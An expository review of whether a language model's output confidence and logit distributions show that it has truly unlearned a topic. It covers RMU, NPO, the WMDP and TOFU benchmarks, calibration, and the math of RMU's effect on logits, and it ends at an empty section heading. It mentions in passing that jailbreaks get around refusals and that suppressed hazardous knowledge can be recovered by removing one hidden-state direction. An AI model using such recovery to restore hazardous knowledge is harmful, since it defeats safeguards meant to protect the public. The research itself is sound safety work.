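# Output confidence and logit distributions as evidence of whether a language model has unlearned a topic

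## Unlearning, logits and confidence

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a machine-learning model after training, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel, or a whole topic like the engineering of viruses. With large language models, developers usually do this by training the model a little further to try to undo part of the earlier training. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because what the model has learned is stored across billions of numerical parameters, with no separate entry for the topic that someone could check. Researchers therefore ask the model questions about the topic and count the correct answers. Some also examine how confident the model is, using the raw scores (logits) it computes for each possible next word. Most of the evidence on those scores comes from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

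### Why developers unlearn, and what success would be

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three motives for unlearning, which are privacy, copyright and safety. Models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training text, such as social security numbers and passages from the Harry Potter novels (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024). European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles.

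The safety reason for unlearning is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Developers already train models to refuse requests for this knowledge, but users can often get around a refusal with a specially worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would be safer, because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Their argument depends on unlearning actually removing the knowledge.

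Every unlearning method must specify a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. Ideally, the unlearned model would match a reference model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Xu and colleagues define the strict version of this goal, exact unlearning, in terms of probability. Because training involves random choices, the same data can produce many different sets of parameters, so exact unlearning requires the unlearned parameters to follow the same distribution as the retrained ones. Matching a retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts would not be enough to meet this definition.

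Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so people look for shortcuts. Broad topics are a further difficulty, because knowledge of a subject like virology may come from countless documents that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues used research papers as a stand-in forget set for biology, documents from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. In such cases researchers normally have no reference model to compare with. Some settle for a looser aim, which is that the model should decline to produce forget-set content, whatever remains in its parameters. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this heuristic unlearning in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

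### Removal, suppression and damage

Suppose a model answered a question about viruses correctly before unlearning and answers it wrongly afterwards. The knowledge may have been removed from the model, or it may have been suppressed, meaning it is still there but doesn't reach the output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance, since suppression methods act on what a model outputs. The difference also matters for safety, because someone with the right prompt or access to the parameters may be able to recover suppressed knowledge.

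General damage to a model can also produce wrong answers. A model that can no longer write a sentence or follow an instruction will fail questions about cookery as well as questions about viruses. Zhang and colleagues documented this with gradient ascent, an early method that reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set. The model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. Its forgetting, measured against a reference model, improved briefly and then got worse.

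### Methods and benchmarks

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve recent methods into three families, and this section describes one method from each. Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Further training pushes the hidden states of forget-set text toward a fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps those of retain-set text close to their values in the base model, the model before unlearning.

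Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability than the base model does. If r is the unlearned model's probability for a piece of text divided by the base model's, the loss is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The loss levels off as r approaches zero, so NPO, unlike gradient ascent, has less effect on a text once it has become improbable.

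Refusal training teaches the model to replace its original answers with refusals. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) paired forget-set questions with variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained on those pairs together with the retain set. Other versions train the model to prefer a refusal over the original answer.

Researchers mostly measure unlearning with a few standard sets of questions. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues excluded sensitive information, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it. To check the proxy, they held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Researchers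 usually use WMDP alongside MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which accuracy should stay the same after unlearning.

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all the pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, and a reference model is easy to make by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the other authors. The setup loses some realism, however. Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning itself lowers a model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning begins. Facts added through brief fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than knowledge learned from many sources. TOFU therefore gives a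 cleaner comparison than WMDP but is further from the case that matters for safety.

### What accuracy leaves out

The usual evidence for successful unlearning is a fall in accuracy on WMDP with little change on MMLU. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports typical figures for RMU on the open model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Guessing among four options would score 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP and MMLU accuracy to evaluate its new method.

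A model that scores 57% on MMLU has kept some general ability. But we can tell little about how a model chose its answers from a score near 25% on the topic it was meant to forget, because a model that picked option D every time would also score about 25%, however much it knew. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they introduced WMDP, noting that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer.

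Fan and colleagues give an example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The base model correctly picked option B on a question about the risks of synthesising virus genomes. After either NPO or RMU, it picked D, so the two unlearned models score the same on accuracy for this question. Asked to answer in its own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, while the RMU model wrote ordinary words that did not amount to an answer. One question is weak evidence, but the free answers also differed on average. Both methods left WMDP accuracy near chance, at 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU. When Fan and colleagues had a second model judge whether each free answer contained the correct fact, the share that did was 70% for the base model, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. Some of the difference between the two methods probably reflects damage to the NPO model rather than more thorough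 unlearning, since its MMLU accuracy was 46%, against 60% for RMU.

Accuracy records only which option the model ranked first. If the correct option's probability falls from 81% to 30% but is still the highest, accuracy stays the same. A drop from 26% to 24%, however, can turn a right answer into a wrong one even though the model's preferences have hardly changed. Maini and colleagues describe a related "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to answer incorrectly but assigns the true answer the same probability as before. Feng and colleagues show that accuracy can also depend on whether the evaluator compares the option letters or the full text of the options. These problems gave researchers reason to look at the model's output scores, which requires no further training and no access to hidden states.

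### From logits to confidence

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score that can be any number, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a model is asked which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with the options (A) carbon dioxide, (B) oxygen, (C) nitrogen and (D) hydrogen, and its logits for the four letters are 20, 18, 17 and 17. Li and colleagues count the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer, which here is A.

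The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With a, b, c and d for the four logits:

p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)

Here e^20 is about 485 million, e^18 about 66 million and e^17 about 24 million. The four terms add up to about 599 million, which gives A a probability of 81%, B 11%, and C and D 4% each. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A's logit is 2 higher than B's, which makes A e^2, or about 7.4, times as probable as B.

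Several quantities can summarise how confident such an answer is:

- MaxLogit is the largest logit at one position. Dang and colleagues take it over the whole vocabulary, at each token of a generated answer.
- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely token or option.
- Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is the sum of −p · log₂ p over the options, and for four options it runs from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when each has 25%.
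- The margin is the gap between the top two options, here in percentage points of probability.

These measures can disagree. Subtracting 8 from every logit in the example leaves the options at 12, 10, 9 and 9. This divides every term in the softmax formula by the same factor, about 3,000, which cancels out. MaxLogit drops from 20 to 12, but the probabilities don't change, and the first option still gets 81%. Four equal logits of 20 would give the same MaxLogit as the original example, but each option would get 25%.

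| Logits of A, B, C, D | MaxLogit | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 17, 17 | 20 | 81% | 0.97 bits | 70 points |
| 12, 10, 9, 9 | 12 | 81% | 0.97 bits | 70 points |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 25% | 2 bits | 0 points |

If MaxLogit is lower in an unlearned model than in its base model, the unlearned model may have become less confident, or all its logits may have shifted down together.

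A's probability also depends on which tokens are counted. The table counts only the four letters, but the model divides its probability over the entire vocabulary. Suppose one other token, perhaps the start of a refusal, has a logit of 15. With the letters at their original values, it barely matters, and A keeps about 81%. If the four letters' logits each fall by 8 while the other token's stays at 15, A drops to about 5% of the total and nearly all the rest goes to the other token. An evaluator who compares only the letters would still record 81% for A. "Low confidence" can thus mean that the model now gives the options similar probabilities, or that it gives all of them little probability compared with other tokens. Only the first suggests that it cannot tell which option is right.

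### The inference under test

The claim at issue is that a model no longer knows a topic if it answers questions on it with low or flat confidence. This claim has some basis. Dang and colleagues cite earlier findings that neural networks tend to give lower confidence scores to unfamiliar inputs, and that language models tend to be less confident in their wrong multiple-choice answers than in their right ones. They argue that RMU makes the logits on forget-set questions more random, and that the resulting low confidence explains the wrong or nonsensical answers.

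Low confidence on a topic does not establish that a model has lost the knowledge, even if losing it would lower confidence, because suppression or damage could lower confidence too. Low confidence supports removal over these alternatives only to the extent that it is more likely after removal. If a model that merely suppresses a topic is just as likely to produce flat scores as one that has lost it, flat scores give no reason to favour removal over suppression, however large the drop from the base model.

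## How well confidence tracks knowledge in ordinary models

The case for reading low confidence as lost knowledge comes from models that have not undergone unlearning. In most of these models, high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones, though the size of the difference varies widely between them.

### Early results from classifiers

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed maximum softmax probability as a simple way to detect both a classifier's mistakes and inputs unlike anything in its training data. Most of the classifiers they tested were small networks that sorted images or texts into a fixed list of classes.

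They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For spotting mistakes, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its two wrong answers have 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Confidence unrelated to correctness would score about 50%, and confidence that was always higher for right answers than for wrong ones would score 100%.

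Hendrycks and Gimpel used image classifiers' confidence to detect their mistakes, with an AUROC of 97%, 93% and 87% on three standard datasets. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was still 86%, 80% and 66%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this high confidence to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps in probability. They concluded that a confidence score is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the same classifier's scores on other inputs.

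One of their tests comes close to measuring how a model treats a topic it never learned. They trained a classifier to sort posts from 15 internet discussion groups, then gave it posts from five other groups. The classifier was somewhat less confident on the unfamiliar subjects, but its confidence still averaged 65%, far above the 7% or so that each class would get from an even spread over 15 classes.

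Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) describe a further weakness of maximum softmax probability in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. A classifier with 1,000 classes may split its probability among several that look alike, even when the image is familiar. The largest logit doesn't shrink when other logits are also high. Using it as the confidence score instead, a method called MaxLogit, raised average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 85.2% to 87.2% on a collection with 1,000 classes, and from 76.0% to 85.8% on one with 365. With only ten classes, the gain was about 0.1 percentage points.

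Language models can also spread probability over several good answers. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a question with many presidents' names as correct answers, for which the most likely first token had a probability of only 37.7%. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one (61.7% versus 48.0%), but its entropy-based confidence score was lower (65.6 versus 71.6). Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because only one option is correct. They are also closer to the ten-class case than to the 1,000-class one, so there is little reason to expect MaxLogit to have an advantage on them.

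### Multiple-choice answers from chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit on 14 chat models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each model to reply with a letter, then recorded both measures at the position of that letter. The table gives some of their results for MMLU. OpenAI did not provide logits for GPT-4 Turbo.

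| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 25.7% | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2% | 62.2% | 59.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7% | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.4% | 63.9% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.4% | 85.2% | – |

More accurate models generally had more informative confidence scores. Across all five question sets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.83 for maximum softmax probability and 0.91 for MaxLogit. This is partly expected, because Falcon 7B was close to guessing, and confidence should not distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Mixtral was an exception, with fairly good accuracy but confidence scores that were only weakly informative.

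MaxLogit was the weaker signal for most of the models that Plaut and colleagues tested, so its advantage with images did not extend to them. The tasks differ, though, since Hendrycks and colleagues were looking for unfamiliar images, while Plaut and colleagues were looking for wrong answers to ordinary questions.

Mistral 7B is especially relevant because Zephyr-7B, on which Dang and colleagues tested RMU, is a fine-tuned version of it. An AUROC of 64.5% means that if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one will have the higher confidence about a third of the time. Confidence is therefore too weak a signal to show whether the model knows the answer to any single question, though average confidence over many questions can still differ reliably.

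### Calibration and the effect of chat training

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. In a calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level. Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

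A model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or good calibration and a low AUROC. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model that always has 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its AUROC is 100%, but its calibration is poor. A model with 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are right, but its AUROC is only 50%. This matters for unlearning because an evaluator who notes that average confidence has fallen to 30% is relying on the value of the score, and a good AUROC does not show that this value matches the model's accuracy.

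The best evidence for good calibration comes from models without chat training. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU and several other question sets when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the answer, and worse again when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, later found that such models are well calibrated on open-ended questions too, using a measure based on the meaning of repeated answers.

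Chat training usually makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent open models with their chat versions on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, but calibration error rose from 6.6 to 16.7 points. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.1% and calibration error from 6.2 to 42.1 points. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, mostly because of the training itself. The chat format of the prompt added less than 3 points.

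A model's confidence can change while its accuracy stays almost the same, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of chat training, and 74.0% after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's work as evidence that this kind of training harms calibration.

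Some of the damage to calibration is a change in the scale of the logits. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing their logits by 2.5 before applying the softmax largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. This divisor is called the temperature. In the photosynthesis example from the previous section, dividing by 2.5 turns the logits 20, 18, 17 and 17 into 8, 7.2, 6.8 and 6.8. Option A is still the answer, but its probability drops from 81% to 49%.

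### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than that of most models Plaut and colleagues tested. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) examined "decision models", which give a probability for the option they select, on 1,273 questions. AUROC was 78% for Kev 4B, just under 90% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 90% for JEV 1.13. Even among answers with at least 90% confidence, GPT-6 Luna Decisions got 2.7% wrong and Solar Decide got 10.8% wrong.

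*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 decision models on the same questions in several languages. In English, average confidence was only 0.4 points above accuracy, and AUROC was 88.9%. In the other languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence dropped only about half as much, by 1.8 points.

Results for general-purpose language models are weaker. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports AUROCs on medical questions of 73.6% in English and 64.8% in Arabic for a Qwen model, and 61.5% and 59.5% for a Jais model. Using the margin between the top two options instead of the maximum probability changed these figures by less than 2 points. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) measures confidence as the probability of the whole written answer and reports an AUROC of about 62% for Llama-3.2-1B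 on one benchmark. Most unlearning experiments use small models, so these figures are probably a better guide to those experiments than the 90% reached by the best decision models.

Confidence may be an even less reliable signal on unlearning benchmarks such as WMDP, which mainly aim to test knowledge. Tao (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models and found that their uncertainty estimates were less reliable on questions that depend on knowledge than on those that depend on reasoning.

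### Comparing two models on the same questions

Every AUROC figure above comes from comparing answers within one unaltered model. Unlearning studies instead compare the base model with the unlearned model on the same questions. The unlearning training may have changed the scale of the logits as well as what the model knows.

The scale of the logits hardly matters within one model. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved logits of two large models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Calibration error changed, particularly for one of the models, but the answers stayed the same and AUROC barely changed. Scale does matter a great deal when comparing two models. If unlearning only divided every logit by 2.5, the probability of the chosen answer in the photosynthesis example would fall from 81% to 49% and MaxLogit from 20 to 8, even though the model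 had lost no knowledge.

If only the scale of the logits had changed, accuracy would stay the same, so the cause could be identified. But when accuracy falls as well, the drop in confidence alone does not show how much is due to lost knowledge and how much to a change of scale. Checking confidence on unrelated questions, such as those in MMLU, would help if the scale had changed everywhere. It would not detect a change confined to the forget-set topic, and methods like RMU are meant to affect only that topic.

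Language models have parts that adjust confidence largely separately from the answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the final layer that change the entropy of the output with little effect on which token ranks highest. They work through LayerNorm, which rescales the hidden state before the model computes its logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium by disabling three of these neurons. The loss changed substantially in the original model but hardly at all in versions without LayerNorm. Neither study involved unlearning, but further training could in principle alter confidence through these neurons while leaving stored facts in place.

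Comparing two models on the same questions also removes a source of signal. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a model can achieve a good AUROC partly by being less confident on those. This general difficulty is the same for both models, so it cannot help tell them apart. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4-E4B. Certainty scores ranked different questions fairly well (75% to 78% on a measure similar to AUROC) but were weaker at telling right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC of 64% to 67%).

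In a rare test across models, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, and trained each to estimate the probability that it could answer a trivia question. On the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%.

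The estimates differed in the right direction, but by only 5 to 7 points. These were specially trained estimates rather than ordinary output probabilities. The two models also had similar abilities, so a model that had truly lost a whole topic might differ more from its base model. But rescaling the logits could easily hide a difference this small, since dividing them by 2.5 moved confidence by 32 points in the photosynthesis example.

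## Why steering a model's hidden states should change its logits

Dang and colleagues derived a prediction of how unlearning with RMU changes a model's logits. They argue that RMU moves the hidden states of all forget-set text to nearly the same place, and that the rest of the network turns these states into logits that vary randomly around one set of values. They take this randomness as a sign of low confidence. If RMU works exactly as intended, the logits should cluster as they predict, but this does not imply that the model has low confidence.

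### The RMU loss

RMU trains the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = average over forget-set text of ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α × average over retain-set text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state that the model being trained computes for text x at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the base model's hidden state for the same text and layer. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in two lists.

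The vector u has as many entries as the hidden state. Li and colleagues drew each entry at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, then scaled the vector to unit length and kept it fixed throughout training. The scale c sets how far the target lies in the direction of u, and α sets the weight of the retain-set term. They used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, so the later layers keep the base model's parameters.

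*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the forget-set term into the squared distance from the average hidden state to the target and the spread of the individual hidden states around that average. Suppose hidden states were single numbers, the target was 5, and two tokens had hidden states of 3 and 7. Their average is on target, but the loss is still 4, and it reaches zero only when both tokens are at 5. RMU therefore moves the hidden states and also collapses them together, and the prediction about logits depends mostly on the collapse.

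### From hidden states to logits

Dang and colleagues assume that RMU succeeds almost perfectly. For every token of a forget-set text, the hidden state at the chosen layer becomes

h = cu + ε

where ε is a small random error. Each number in ε comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η.

Let g stand for everything the later layers do to the hidden state, and W for the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. The logits are W g(h), which under the assumption is W g(cu + ε). Because ε is small, we can approximate g near cu by a straight line, using its value at cu plus its slope times ε:

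g(cu + ε) ≈ g(cu) + Jε

J is the Jacobian of g at cu, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. Multiplying by W gives

logits ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε

The first part is the same for every prompt, and only ε varies. A constant plus a weighted sum of normal variables is normal, so the logits are approximately normal, with mean W g(cu) and covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. This result is Proposition 1 of Dang and colleagues.

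The covariance is a table with one row and one column per token. Its diagonal holds the variance of each token's logit, and the other entries show how strongly two tokens' logits move together. The logits vary more if the hidden states are more scattered (η), if the later layers amplify small differences (J), or if W turns those differences into large changes in the logits. Dang and colleagues note that RMU leaves W unchanged, but that the later layers are too nonlinear to analyse J completely. The proposition therefore gives the distribution's approximate shape but not its centre or width.

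The derivation also treats g as a function of a single hidden state, although the later layers of a language model combine the hidden states of all the earlier tokens in the prompt. This makes no difference if every token has exactly the hidden state cu, because any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. But a test prompt also contains ordinary words, such as an opening line announcing multiple-choice questions, and RMU's retain-set term trains the model to preserve its original hidden states on ordinary text. If those tokens keep their own hidden states, the logits can still vary with the prompt.

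A single forget-set term can nevertheless affect an ordinary question. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of a virus. Accuracy after RMU was 19% lower than the base model's. The resulting changes in hidden states looked roughly Gaussian along their two main directions and were centred near zero. This gives some support for modelling the disturbance to an ordinary question as Gaussian noise, but it does not test whether forget-set text collapses to cu.

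### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "virus", "protein" and "the", and hidden states of two numbers, and W g(cu) gives these tokens logits of 12, 10 and 9. The first number in ε adds twice its value to the logits of "virus" and "the", and the second adds its value to the logits of "protein" and "the". The table shows three questions that the base model answers differently.

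| Question | Base model's logits | ε | Unlearned model's logits | MaxLogit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 11, 9 | 0.1, −0.1 | 12.2, 9.9, 9.1 | 18 and 12.2 |
| 2 | 8, 14, 10 | −0.1, 0.1 | 11.8, 10.1, 8.9 | 14 and 11.8 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 21 | 0, 0.1 | 12.0, 10.1, 9.1 | 21 and 12.0 |

The base model's MaxLogit ranges from 14 to 21, and the unlearned model's from 11.8 to 12.2. If η is 0.01, the standard deviation of the logit is 0.2 for "virus", 0.1 for "protein" and about 0.22 for "the". The logits of "virus" and "the" tend to rise and fall together because both depend on the first number in ε.

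The unlearned model answers "virus" every time, with a probability between 81% and 87%. Its confidence is fairly high but hardly depends on the question.

### Where the peak lies and what shape it has

MaxLogit fell in the example only because W g(cu) was 12, 10 and 9. Nothing in the derivation prevents the later layers from turning cu into logits of 25, 10 and 9 instead. The distribution would then have been just as narrow, but its peak would have been above every MaxLogit of the base model.

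Dang and colleagues infer low confidence from random logits because networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The later layers have probably never received anything like cu, so a lower top-token probability is a reasonable guess. But the digit classifier was highly confident about random noise, so confidence does not always drop. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that unlearned models often give their top token a very high probability.

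The proposition also concerns all the logits, whereas MaxLogit is the largest of them, and the largest of several normal variables is not necessarily normal. If one token's logit is always the largest by a wide margin, as it is for "virus", MaxLogit equals that logit and follows a normal distribution. If two tokens instead had independent normal logits, each with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.2, MaxLogit would average about 12.11 and have a slightly longer tail on the high side. The tail becomes more pronounced as more tokens have similarly high logits. The roughly normal MaxLogit distribution that Dang and colleagues later measured is therefore compatible with their proposition but does not follow from it alone.

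### What the scale c does

Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger c makes the logits more random. Because u is random, scaling it by c multiplies its variance by c². They reason that this extra variance could make both g(cu) and its slopes more variable.

But this variance describes differences between models. If someone ran RMU many times with a new u each time, a larger c might spread the resulting models' typical logits further apart. Within one model, u is fixed, so cu is constant however large c is. The variation between prompts comes from ε, so a histogram of one model's answers cannot show the variance of u.

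A larger c could make the logits of a single model less random. Zephyr-7B rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each later layer uses it, and again before computing the logits. An error of 0.1 changes the direction of a vector of length 65 much less than that of a vector of length 6.5. If the errors stay the same size, the logits should eventually vary less as c grows.

Unlearning does not seem to require u to be random either. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces u with a vector associated with truthfulness in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still unlearned the WMDP topics under RMU, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Li and colleagues had earlier steered hidden states toward those of a novice in the subject. They found that the effect came from making the hidden states larger rather than from the particular direction,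 and switched to a random vector for simplicity.

The value of c partly determines whether the assumption holds. When Dang and colleagues compared several values on Zephyr-7B, the hidden states of forget-set text aligned more closely with u as c increased, and at the larger values most of them pointed almost exactly along u. Accuracy on WMDP also fell further, but large values caused a significant drop on MMLU.

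The choice of layer matters for the same reason. With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, forget-set hidden states start out shorter than 6.5 and grow toward that length during training. In the later layers, they start out longer and hardly change, so the loss never gets close to its minimum. An RMU model trained at layer 20 with c at 6.5 would not satisfy the assumption, so the derivation would give no reason to expect its logits to cluster.

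The remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length for each text to a multiple of the base model's hidden-state length. Compared with ordinary RMU, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions by a further 15.6 points on average across layers 11 to 31. It also changes the prediction slightly. Because target lengths now differ between texts, even perfect training would place the texts' hidden states along a line rather than at one point.

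### Methods that do not set a target

The assumption describes an ideal version of RMU, but NPO lowers the probability of forget-set text without specifying what the hidden states should be. After NPO, a model could have quite different hidden states for two questions and still assign a low probability to the original answer to each.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues try to extend the argument to NPO and similar methods. They assume the loss is locally convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction around the current hidden state. Adding small random noise to the hidden state then raises the average loss, much as moving from 0 to 1 or −1 raises x² from 0 to 1. Since NPO also raises the loss on forget-set text, they conclude it acts like noise.

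This does not follow, because training can raise the loss in many other ways. They also acknowledge that local convexity is hard to guarantee in a deep network, and that noise would lower the loss around a local maximum. They did find that an intermediate layer became less sensitive to added noise after both RMU and methods like NPO, so the two groups have something in common. But a higher loss means only that the original answer has become less likely, not that different questions get the same logits or that MaxLogit falls.

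### What a narrow distribution would mean

If the assumption held, narrow logits on forget-set questions would mean that the output no longer depended on the question. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious author from TOFU whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. If the questions about each parent lead to the same hidden state, the later layers cannot distinguish them, and the model must answer both the same way.

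Their experiments suggest that this kind of collapse can affect more than the target knowledge. They taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget some of the occupations but keep the majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19% (guessing among the eight majors would score 12.5%). Shkabrii and colleagues' method, which makes hidden states uninformative about the next token without forcing them together, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%.

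A model whose output does not depend on the question may still have the knowledge in its parameters. RMU leaves the later layers untouched, so any facts stored there remain, even if the collapsed hidden states no longer trigger their recall. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as mostly flooding the hidden states with "junk" when a prompt concerns a hazardous topic. Removing one direction from those hidden states largely restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. The collapse was therefore hiding that part, while the knowledge that was not recovered may or may not have been erased.

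Final hidden states can differ even when the logits are similar. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) defines directions in the hidden state to which W is nearly insensitive. Two hidden states that differ only along such a direction produce almost the same logits, so the last layer could contain information about the answer that has almost no effect on the logits.

A model can also lack the knowledge without its output collapsing. Shkabrii and colleagues asked a model retrained without data about the fictitious author what the author's parents did for a living. It answered fluently but incorrectly that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer.

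## What the logits of unlearned models look like

Dang and colleagues found that RMU lowered MaxLogit in Zephyr-7B and made it vary less. Fan and colleagues found that RMU left the logits of the answer letters in Llama-3-8B-Instruct close to their original profile, while NPO flattened them and gave much higher logits to meaningless tokens. The two RMU results seem to conflict, but they come from different models and mostly different tokens.

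### MaxLogit before and after RMU

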